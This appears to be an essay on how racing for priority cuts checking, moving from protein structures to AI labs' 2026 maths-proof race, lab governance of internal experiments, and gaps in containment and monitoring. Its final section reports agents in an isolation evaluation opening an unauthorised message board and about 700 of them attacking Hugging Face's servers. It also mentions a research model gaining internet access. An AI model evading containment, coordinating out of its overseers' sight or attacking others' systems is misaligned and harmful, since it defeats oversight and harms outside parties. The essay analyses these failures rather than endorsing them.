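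At an AI lab, the benefit of rewarding whoever is first depends on whether researchers may publish what they find. A lab may block a paper on how agents can escape from a test because it wants to hide a weakness in its product, and other labs then miss the warning. The lab can still win fame by announcing results without the methods, so it still has a reason to be first. Strict publication limits may therefore preserve the pressure to hurry while removing much of the disclosure that justifies the reward.

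## How racing to be first cuts checking short

A team that fears a rival can finish sooner by working longer hours, which mostly affects the team itself, or by skipping checks, which affects everyone who relies on the result. Charles Darwin complained that naming species after the people who first described them rewarded "hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein tested this idea in *Race to the Bottom*, using the same protein archive they had used to measure how much credit scientists lose by coming second.

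### Why the most promising work is the most rushed

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists have the same idea, and neither knows how far the other has got. Each decides how long to work before publishing. Working longer produces a better result, which earns more credit, but also gives the other scientist a better chance of publishing first.

A simpler example, with invented numbers and not taken from their paper, shows how this works. Suppose the quality of a project after m months is 1 − e^(−m/6), which rises quickly at first and then more slowly towards a maximum of 1. The chance that no rival has finished by then is e^(−λm), where λ is roughly the chance that a rival finishes in any one month. If only the winner gets credit, and better work gets more of it, the team can expect a reward of

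(1 − e^(−m/6)) × e^(−λm)

Each further month raises the first factor and lowers the second. The reward is largest at m = 6 × ln(1 + 1/(6λ)).

| λ (monthly risk of being beaten) | Best time to stop | Quality | Chance that a rival has already won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.8 months | 0.77 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 months | 0.45 | 52% |

The team with faster rivals does best for itself by stopping much sooner and accepting a much worse result, though it still loses slightly more than half of its races. Working for 8.8 months would cut its expected reward from 0.22 to 0.13.

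Now suppose the runner-up keeps 79% of the credit, as in structural biology. With the same fast rivals, the expected reward is 0.41 after 3.6 months and 0.64 after 8.8 months, and it keeps rising every month after that, so rushing gains nothing. This is partly because fast rivals will probably win whatever the team does, so the team has little to lose by waiting. With the slower rivals, the team would have a reason to stop only after about 23 months.

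Hill and Stein's own model also allows for ordinary impatience, so even a scientist with no rivals stops at some point. Hill and Stein show that each scientist stops when

Q′/Q = r + g(a − b) / (Δ × [2a − g(a − b)])

The left side is the rate at which quality (Q) is improving, as a share of the quality reached so far. It falls as the project matures. The right side is the loss from waiting. Impatience contributes r, and the rest comes from the fear of being beaten. The chance that a rival has started the same project is g, the credit for first and second place is a and b, and the longest possible gap between the two starting dates is Δ.

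Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a rival, and that any rival started within a year of it. If the winner gets all the credit, the risk of being beaten adds about 2.8% a month to what the team expects to lose by waiting. If the runner-up keeps 79% of the credit, the risk adds about 0.5% a month. Structural biologists expected, on average, to lose 59% of the credit if they were beaten. A team with that expectation would put the added loss at about 1.4% a month, three times what is justified by the 79% that runners-up really keep.

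The project's importance doesn't appear in this formula. An important result earns more in both first and second place, so importance alone gives nobody a reason to stop early. But it attracts rivals, because scientists put more effort into starting promising projects. This raises g, so everyone who has started stops sooner. In the model, therefore, scientists hurry most on the most important questions. Someone who cared only about the knowledge, and not about who found it, would let each project run as long as it would without a rival.

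In the model, rivalry does some good at the beginning, when nobody knows whether the project will work, because two teams are more likely than one to get it started. Once one team has done that, a second team only makes the work more rushed. Structural biologists used to have an informal rule that limited rivalry at this later stage. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, which is often the hardest step, others usually let it finish without competition. The rule became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

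### What the protein archive shows

To find a protein's structure, biologists grow crystals of it, fire X-rays at them, and build a model of the molecule that fits the resulting pattern. With more time, they can grow better crystals and fit the model more closely. The archive calculates or verifies three measures of quality, so scientists can't exaggerate how good their work is. The measures are how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model predicts the tenth of the data that the scientist set aside, and how many parts of the molecule bend at implausible angles. Hill and Stein combined the three measures into one index.

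They also estimated how promising each protein had looked at the start by predicting citations from facts that scientists knew then, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. The prediction was rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in citations. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

Among 16,215 proteins whose structures ordinary university and company labs solved for the first time, the promising ones were about 4 percentage points, or more than 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race than the unpromising ones. Labs finished the promising ones over two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality followed a bell curve, a typical promising structure would be worse than about three quarters of the unpromising ones.

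Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap arises because promising proteins are harder to solve. When they adjusted for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of difficulty, the gap shrank by only about 10%. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists choose promising proteins. In that comparison, the quality gap shrank by about a quarter but remained clear, while the difference in speed became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

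The best evidence that credit is responsible comes from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins, partly to make later structures easier to solve. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs, so they have much less reason to worry about being first. The table shows how time and quality differed between unpromising and promising proteins in each kind of lab.

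| Change from unpromising to promising proteins | Ordinary labs | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to upload | About 2.5 months shorter | Nearly 2 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | About 0.7 lower | About 0.3 lower |

The genomics groups, which cared less about priority, spent more time on important proteins than on less important ones. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between these groups and the others to competition, an effect of over four months in time and 0.4 standard deviations in quality. But the genomics groups' work also got worse as proteins became more promising. Either these groups care about priority a little, or promising proteins are harder in ways that the size of the molecule doesn't capture.

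This comparison also helps separate the effect of credit from that of curiosity. The most promising proteins are probably also the ones that biologists most want to understand. If curiosity had caused the hurry, scientists in the genomics groups should have hurried too, unless they are much less curious than other biologists.

This comparison is not conclusive, because the groups differ from ordinary labs in more than their interest in credit. They credit about eight people per structure, while ordinary labs credit fewer than five, and larger teams may cope better with difficult proteins. They also finish over a year sooner on average, mainly because they often don't write a paper. Quality therefore depends on which work a team skips to save time, not just on how fast it finishes.

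One of Hill and Stein's results fits the argument less well. When two teams had actually raced to solve a protein, scientists finished about five months sooner with almost no loss of quality. Hill and Stein's explanation is that scientists react to the rivals they fear, who may not exist, rather than to those later found in the archive. They tried to get around this problem by comparing human proteins with those of other species, since the medical uses of human proteins attract more competition. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and scientists finished them about two months sooner, with quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. This is reasonable evidence that competition lowers quality only if work on human proteins has no other reason to be of lower quality.

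Competition speeds up research only modestly. In an early version of the study, it cut research time from about 1.9 years to 1.7, according to *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?* in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun. The newsletter concludes that the incentives are worth improving but that science is far from broken.

### Paying for the work twice

Hasty work does little harm if others can easily add to it. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, an ornithologist who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If he had rushed out a survey of 350 species a year earlier, somebody else could have added the rest without repeating his work. But a biologist who wants to improve a poor protein structure usually has to grow new crystals and start almost from the beginning.

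Poor structures can still help show roughly what a protein does. Designing a drug needs more detail, and by one common standard about 35% of the ordinary labs' structures didn't have enough. Hill and Stein found that other scientists eventually repaired about three quarters of the damage from racing, measured by the best version of each structure in the archive. On average, a better version took 3.1 years to appear and the best one took 4.1 years.

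They estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, assuming about $120,000 per structure. Allowing for different costs per structure widens the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

The upper end of that range probably greatly overstates what racing costs. It counts all 54,816 repeated structures, though only about 20,000 of them were clearly improvements on the original made outside a race. Biologists also solve a protein's structure again for other reasons, such as to see how a drug attaches to it. Even the lower figure assumes that a more careful first team would have made the later improvement unnecessary, which isn't true where better equipment made the improvement possible.

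### What scientists say they would leave out

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment, because archive data can't rule out every other explanation. In 2023 they asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and 309 answered in full. They randomly assigned each biologist to read that the chance of another team doing very similar work was either below 10% or above 90%. The biologists then said how long they would take to submit a paper and which of six checks they would do before submitting.

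Those who thought they had a rival planned to take 11 months, compared with 17 for those who thought they had none. The difference in checking was much smaller. On an index that scored each planned check as 1 for yes, ½ for maybe and 0 for no, the average was 3.4% lower for those who thought they had a rival, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in 25. The clearest difference was that fewer of them planned additional experiments to support their result. They also planned less proofreading. There was no detectable difference in plans to review their code, review their analysis or search the literature. Fewer planned to repeat their main experiment, but that difference could easily be chance.

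The biologists cut a third of the time but only a small part of the checking. Perhaps they would put other projects aside or work longer hours, in which case much of the hurry would be harmless. Or the index may have missed most of the reduction in checking, because someone who ticks "thorough code review" may spend a week on it without a rival but only an afternoon with one. People may also be reluctant to admit that they would skip a check.

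Biologists in the experiment also expected more promising work to attract more rivals. Those who imagined a paper good enough for a leading journal put the chance of having a competitor at 72%, compared with 57% for a paper in an ordinary specialist journal.

Hill and Stein extended the survey to fields such as ecology, optics and social psychology, and 8,237 scientists completed it. In every field, scientists planned to finish sooner when they had a rival, and in almost every field they planned fewer checks. Structural biologists were unusual only in how strongly they associated important projects with competition, so in other fields the most important work may not be rushed so much more than the rest. About 9% of the scientists contacted replied, so those who feel strongly about competition may be overrepresented.

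### Coloured tiles and simulated scientists

Students in a laboratory game behaved much as the biologists had predicted. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) showed 260 students grids of 25 black tiles. Each tile hid either blue or yellow, and the students had to guess which colour was more common. Before guessing, they could uncover as many tiles as they liked, at one tile a second. They earned 15 cents for a correct guess and lost 15 cents for a wrong one.

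Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the recorded performance of an earlier student, and earned nothing from a grid if that student had already guessed it correctly. Although mistakes cost them money, students with a rival researched each grid less, uncovering 3.7 fewer tiles, and their accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower.

Tiokhin and Derex also tested whether competition makes people work harder. In a second version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could beat a rival by calculating faster, without giving up accuracy. Competing students didn't calculate any faster, and they again uncovered fewer tiles and made more mistakes. Other experiments have found that competition does increase effort, and Tiokhin and Derex suggest that these students guessed early because it was the easier way to win. If so, racing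 is most likely to reduce checking when skipping a check is easier than working faster, as it often is.

The game leaves out a good reason to be careful, which is that a scientist who builds on her own wrong result may waste years. Each grid was separate, so a mistake on one didn't affect the next. Tiokhin and Derex think people would gather more information if later problems depended on earlier ones.

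Competition can also lower standards without anyone intending it. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated a population of scientists who differ in how much data they collect. In a conference summary of the model, Tiokhin and colleagues explain that a larger sample gives a scientist a better chance of a clear result but takes time, during which a rival may publish. Scientists who collect less data win more races, others come to do the same, and samples shrink across the whole population. The decline was smaller when each study was expensive to set up. This might help frontier labs, since someone who has paid for a very large training run has a reason to learn as much as possible from it.

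What's New Under the Sun describes an earlier simulation by Smaldino and McElreath that had a similar result. Labs gained prestige by publishing more papers, and prestigious labs trained the next generation, so careless methods spread even if everyone sincerely believed in them. If frontier labs promote people whose runs finished first, new staff may likewise learn to regard a short safety check as normal. But the simulations can show only that this could happen, because their designers chose rules that reward speed.

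Scientists complain that competition leads to haste. *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2007) describes six group discussions among 51 scientists at major American research universities. Nobody asked them about competition, but they kept bringing it up, and they blamed it for careless research, secrecy and sabotage. In a survey reported in *The culture of scientific research*, 29% of those who commented on the effects of competition mentioned problems such as rushing, less rigorous methods and cutting corners. Scientists in the same survey ranked understanding, benefit to society and curiosity as their main motives, so people who went into science to find things out also feel pressure to be hasty.

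These complaints concern several kinds of competition. The scientists Anderson and colleagues studied felt the most pressure over publications and grants. When researchers in another study, *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, discussed competition for grants, only 9% of their comments concerned questionable research practices. They worried more about broader effects, such as a loss of diversity in research. Competition for funding may therefore do different kinds of damage from competition to be first, and there is stronger evidence that competition to be first leads researchers to cut corners.

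### From poor work to dangerous work

These studies measured blurred protein structures, missing experiments and wrong guesses about coloured tiles, none of which hurts anybody directly. They didn't count accidents. An AI team that rushes a test of its model's mathematical ability may publish a wrong score, which would embarrass the lab but put no one in danger. Racing endangers outsiders only if the team skips safety checks.

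A biologist who spends another month on a structure gets a better structure and more credit for it, so she has a reason to be careful even during a race. An AI team gets no extra credit for spending three more weeks on containment, so if it cared only about credit, it would skip the checks even without a rival. Its only reason to wait is the harm it expects, which is p × s × H in the earlier calculation. A rival makes waiting less attractive by raising G, the value of starting now.

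Some checks protect the result as well as the public. If agents are supposed to solve a hard problem by themselves, a team needs to make sure the agents can't copy an answer from the internet, because a copied solution would earn no credit. We should expect teams racing to be first to be more likely to keep such checks than, for example, a test of whether the agents could damage another company's servers.

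How much checking is lost depends on which work the team shortens. Suppose a project takes 20 weeks, including three weeks of safety checks, and a race shortens it by 11%, the same proportion as for promising proteins. If the team shortens everything equally, it loses about two days of checks, but if it takes the whole 2.2 weeks from the checks, less than one week of checking remains. The surveyed biologists cut much less from their checks than from their total time, which is mildly reassuring. But the clearest cut was in additional experiments, and a three-week containment test is more like an additional experiment than proofreading.

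Cutting checks also means the team knows less about the danger. The students who uncovered fewer tiles guessed with less information, and a team that runs half of its containment tests is less likely to find a fault. Its estimate of p may stay the same while the real chance of a breach rises.

Hill and Stein mention one case closer to public safety. AstraZeneca accidentally gave half doses to some volunteers in its COVID-19 vaccine trial, probably because of extreme time pressure. The reported damage was to confidence in the results, which the company could have restored by enrolling new volunteers and starting again. But the company also had a good reason to hurry, since people were dying of COVID-19, so the mistake is weak evidence about rivalry for credit.

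An AI lab can't always repair its mistakes by redoing the work. Another biologist can replace a poor structure for about $120,000, but running an AI agent again more carefully doesn't recover data that the first run exposed or repair the computers it damaged. In both fields, much of the harm falls on other people. In structural biology they are mostly other scientists, who knew the work might be rough, but in AI they may never have heard of the experiment.

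Commercial motives may encourage more careful checking. What's New Under the Sun describes a study by Bikard of 39 discoveries that university and company scientists had made independently. Patents were 23% less likely to cite the university paper than the company paper on the same discovery. Inventors told Bikard that they trusted company research more, because a company needs its drug to work and an error along the way will ruin it. An AI lab that plans to sell a model similarly has a reason to find faults that would annoy customers, but it has less reason to find faults that would hurt only other people, unless it expects lawsuits or bad publicity.

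Hill and Stein give three conditions for their findings to apply in another field: researchers must agree on which projects are promising, coming second must carry a real penalty, and quality must come from steady work instead of sudden insight. AI researchers seem to agree on what is promising where labs pursue famous unsolved problems or the next, larger model. Safety checking depends on steady work, because more hours of testing usually find more faults. It is unclear whether AI meets the condition about coming second, since a lab's penalty may be larger or smaller than a biologist's.

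People can also be careless without a race, as Daghlian and Slotin were at Los Alamos. To show that racing causes accidents, a researcher would need to compare similar experiments with and without a known competitor. An AI lab could do this with its own records by counting the hours of containment testing before each large agent run and the faults found afterwards. If testing fell only when staff knew that another lab was attempting the same result, and more faults followed, that would be much better evidence than protein structures can provide.

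## The 2026 contest between AI labs over mathematical proofs

The studies of racing looked at protein structures and guesses about coloured tiles. A more relevant example came in September 2026, when OpenAI launched a very large agent run after hearing a rumour that someone else already had the result.

The result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would no longer describe the fluid if blowup occurred. Since 2000 the question has been one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Mathematicians could settle it by proving that the flow always stays smooth or by finding a case of blowup, with or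 without a smooth outside force pushing the fluid.

### From a rumour to a proof

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had been looking for cases of blowup for about a year. They used a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, and worked with several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. According to The Pioneer, they got their main result on 15 August, showing that blowup can occur under a smooth outside force in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. On 22 August they verified the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. They then began to rewrite the AI-written proof so that people could read it.

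On 28 August OpenAI started training a new internal model that turned out to be unusually good at mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard rumours on Tuesday 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set the new model to work on all the open ones. The agents found a Navier–Stokes proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started, so the run must have begun within roughly a day of the rumour.

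The agents worked in groups and could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the flow stays smooth, and others looked for blowup. Nearly 100 agents first solved the Euler problem with no outside force, which took about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then thought Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Partway through, they switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming thinner and faster without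 limit while its energy stays finite.

Buckmaster had also heard the rumour and suspected that it was about him. On 3 September he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI, who asked for details and offered computing power. On 6 September OpenAI contacted the pair, believing that they also had a Navier–Stokes proof, and learned that they had instead solved the version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. The rumour was wrong about their result, and OpenAI, like the biologists Hill and Stein studied, had reacted to the competition it believed it faced.

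Buckmaster and Alpöge published on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proof 12 hours later, as Quanta Magazine reports.

### Two accounts of the calls

Buckmaster spoke twice on 6 September with Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author of a possible paper. He also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

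Bubeck gave a different account, reported in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He said they had discussed making Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's own proof. He said he had remarked that this would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work at Anthropic, because he thought a rival's employee shouldn't be an author of OpenAI's work. He denied trying to take Alpöge's name off the pair's own results. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career and said he had retracted it at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Bubeck had acted with integrity. No independent source has established what was said.

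The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic was involved. Buckmaster calls the collaboration purely personal, while Bubeck says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof.

Buckmaster raised the more serious question of whether OpenAI had learned its approach from the pair's unpublished drafts, which they had put into Codex. In a public statement quoted by Live Science, he said he knew of almost nobody else who was using an outside force to attack the problem. According to TNW, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve it. OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said it had investigated and found that their previous two months of Codex prompts could not have influenced the system.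 By 12 September, it had not published the materials behind that finding or the agents' full logs.

The agents could have chosen this method without a leak. OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents every official version of the problem, including the two that allow an outside force. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had worked on such forces for several years, and the agents may have found their research in the stored copy of the internet. But no one could tell where the idea came from without the logs.

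Bubeck had told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. According to OpenAI's description, its researchers chose the problems, moved the agents and passed ideas between groups, which supports Buckmaster on this smaller point. Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so its members may have steered the run without contributing any mathematics.

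The pair hurried too. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, describes their results as hastily published. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers and said he would have liked to spend weeks making them readable, but that outside pressure had prevented it. They still held back a further result because they had not finished verifying it in Lean, a check that protected them from an embarrassing mistake.

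### What the rumour set off

OpenAI says it started when it did because of the rumour and the sudden improvement in its model. It wanted a hard test for the model, so it might have tried the Millennium problems that month even without the rumour, but the rumour best explains why it began on that day.

Altman confirmed that online rumours of a success by Anthropic's models had prompted OpenAI's attempt, writing, "we were curious if ours could do it too". This suggests that OpenAI was more curious about how its model compared with a rival's than about fluids. Someone who only wanted to know whether the equations allow blowup would have had less reason to start after hearing that the problem was solved, because the answer would soon be public.

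There was also a scientific reason to hurry, though OpenAI did not cite it. Once a solution is public, agents may read it or developers may train models on it, so solving the problem no longer shows what a model can do by itself. Even researchers who did not care about credit could have wanted to run the test before anyone published a solution.

Nobody has documented any added danger from the run. OpenAI says it used the same strict safeguards as for all its tests of frontier models, including monitoring and isolation. Noam Brown, one of its researchers, said the model ran on computers with heightened security and no live access to the web. Both accounts come from the company, and neither covers what its staff checked before the launch. Brown also acknowledged that OpenAI's monitors used to cover only models in public use, and TNW notes that no monitoring system caught an earlier incident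 involving a hijacked German wiki.

A lab that has already built and tested good containment can start a new run in a day, so a fast launch is not in itself evidence of carelessness. But this model had been in training for only four days when the run began, and the researchers replaced it with a newer version while the agents were working. They therefore had little time to learn what either version might do as 10,000 copies able to run code. OpenAI's isolation was also not always reliable. Later that month, the company paused its most capable training runs after a research model gained limited internet access.

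In the earlier calculation, the rumour probably raised G, the value of starting now. We don't know whether it also reduced the checking.

### Credit, publicity and money

The $1 million prize can't have been the attraction. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the money, and its executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Mills. Willison estimates that all the text the agents produced, including their work on other problems, would cost $15 million at public prices.

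OpenAI's offers to Buckmaster and Alpöge suggest that it didn't mainly want academic credit either. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck wrote, "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan." But he believed then that the pair had solved the problem first, so he was offering credit he thought OpenAI had already lost. The later offers are better evidence. Altman says OpenAI proposed to let the pair publish first, to suggest that they should receive the prize, and to make Buckmaster lead author of the rewritten proof.

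All of these offers would have left OpenAI with the publicity for building the model. The company said it released the proof to report on the progress of its models, which did not require officially winning the prize. A famous proof can also impress investors and future customers, and it helps recruit researchers who want to work with the strongest model. No public document shows which of these mattered most to the executives who approved the spending. The disagreement over Alpöge's authorship points to commercial rivalry, because Bubeck objected to Alpöge's employer and not to his mathematics.

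Even if the company didn't need scientific recognition, some of its employees may have wanted it for their careers. Outsiders can't distinguish that motive from the company's wish for publicity.

The International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, a contest for school students, offers a simpler comparison. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The organisers had invited DeepMind to take part. Gizmodo cites a report that OpenAI had not entered, and writes that DeepMind announced its score after the organisers had released the students' official results. OpenAI announced its score earlier, as Ars Technica's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* describes.

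The wish for attention explains the timing of OpenAI's 2025 announcement better than curiosity or immediate sales. OpenAI learned nothing by announcing early, because its model had already taken the test. It also wasn't advertising a product people could buy, since it said it would not release anything with that level of ability for a while. That year this motive affected only the announcement, which endangered nobody, but in September 2026 a rival's supposed success affected when OpenAI ran the experiment.

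### Hundreds of proofs in the autumn

By 21 September the new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company released papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the figures four days later. By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and proved special cases of another 27%. One result was a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Another proved that no computer program can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions.

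OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, which made progress on 372 of them, or about one in eleven. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Those numbers are small for 372 problems, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. But only 42% of the results came with a complete computer-checked proof. For the rest, other mathematicians had to do more of the checking, much as biologists have had to redo protein structures that others had rushed.

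Most of these results needed far less computing power than Navier–Stokes. Each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. They conclude that OpenAI could not have used 10,000 agents on each. A lab can therefore compete for many proofs without a run as big as September's. The step towards the Riemann hypothesis was an exception, since OpenAI said it did not come from the standard procedure.

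Anthropic and OpenAI then reached two of the same results at almost the same time. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes the proof, which a computer has checked. Anthropic posted its own refutation and reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on 16 October.

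On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The proofs show that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, can't be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications. Both labs supplied Lean versions, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

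OpenAI may have had its proof that VP ≠ VNP nearly ready and published it when Anthropic's appeared, or the two labs may have agreed on the date. If they were racing, they acted as though hours mattered. In structural biology, though, teams that published within a month of each other received about the same number of citations.

If OpenAI had spent three more weeks checking its containment before starting on the 3-SAT problem, the public would still have had Anthropic's refutation. The delay would mostly have hurt OpenAI, which would have come second.

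Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working after September. They had lost the first race but still had reasons to continue, including the chance to be first to solve the harder version of the problem. On 20 November they released a heavily AI-assisted proof of Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force, which the mathematician Terence Tao discussed on his blog.

### What mathematicians asked for

Mathematicians had begun to set rules before the dispute. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, appeared in June 2026. Its supporters asked for proper attribution, open science and independent review. They also warned, in a passage TNW quotes, that technology companies have a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do.

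On 11 September, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a stronger declaration. Tao (2026), who signed it, reprints the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argued that solving famous problems is only a means to understanding, and that companies were harming mathematics by using them to benchmark their models. They wrote that companies often rushed to announce solutions, which left no time to explain new methods or cite earlier work. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

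Tao signed even though he had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. He later complained that companies were increasingly focused on a race to build powerful AI, whatever its value to society, Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

Some mathematicians thought the medallists had overlooked their own profession's part in this. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, who pointed out that universities and journals had rewarded mathematicians for producing results long before AI companies joined in. In the other reply, Timothy Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher, accepted that AI disrupts a system that gives prestige to whoever first solves a difficult problem. He thought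 mathematicians should welcome the new proofs and look for new questions.

The medallists were worried more about understanding and attribution than about accidents. Five days later, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the speed of AI development and the possible risk to humanity (Green 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*).

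OpenAI responded to the criticism by asking several mathematicians to help set up an outside advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose members take no payment. Hairer (2026), who had signed the medallists' declaration, says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that OpenAI's response to the declaration first prompted the group's formation.

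AGMAI asked mathematicians how labs should release their results and received more than 600 replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026), published on 29 September, recommends that labs stop testing advanced problems on models that outside scientists can't use, and that they release any significant results responsibly. A week later OpenAI published its 372 groups of results, but proofs from later that autumn show that labs continued to test such problems on internal models.

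The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), a new organisation that opposes the companies' methods, called the October release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), AGMAI asked for more speed in one case, telling OpenAI in late October to release another result immediately because the company had finished the Lean version it said it was waiting for. AGMAI's members wanted every mathematician to have access at the same time.

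Scientists' curiosity makes it harder for their disapproval to restrain the labs. Mathematicians can refuse to admire a proof, but many of them still want to read it. Within weeks of the October release, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, they were competing to write the shortest and simplest version of one of OpenAI's proofs. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, reduced it to three pages. Such work helps people understand the result, as the medallists wanted, but it also gives OpenAI the attention that makes another release worthwhile.

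## How AI labs decide whether to run a risky experiment

OpenAI's researchers started the Navier–Stokes run within about a day of hearing a rumour. Eager researchers can launch an experiment that quickly only if nobody else has to approve it, or if the people who approve it are just as eager. AI labs publish much more about approving new products than about approving experiments, but their rules and their failures in 2026 give a rough idea of where a researcher's wishes can decide whether an experiment runs.

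### From idea to launch

The team planning an experiment with AI agents chooses the question, the model, the number of agents and the tools they may use. It probably also makes the first estimate of what could go wrong. The team's curiosity and ambition matter most at this stage, because nobody else has looked at the plan yet.

The team then needs computing power. A small test may need no special permission, but someone senior has to approve a run that costs millions of dollars. Labs say little in public about how they make these decisions. A manager can refuse, but he is a poor check on the team if he wants the result as much as they do, whether for fame or revenue. Teams that compete for the same computers also have a reason to emphasise possible discoveries and say less about the dangers.

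A researcher's wishes should have the least influence in the safety review. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Fortune (2025) reports that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads a four-person panel that can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe.

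But these rules deal mainly with releases. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model whose capabilities reach the level it calls High, but it requires them during development only if the model reaches the next level, Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models the company has released, but covers models it uses internally only in some cases. So a researcher may have been able to experiment with an unreleased model without having to persuade the formal reviewers.

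Rules that depend on a model's capabilities also tend to take effect late, because a lab has to train a model before it can test what the model can do. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities, and only then began to monitor all of Astra's tool use. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Tests can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways when staff began to use it. The company suspended access and designed new tests before letting staff use the model again.

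### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started an evaluation of how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 then took part in an attack that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

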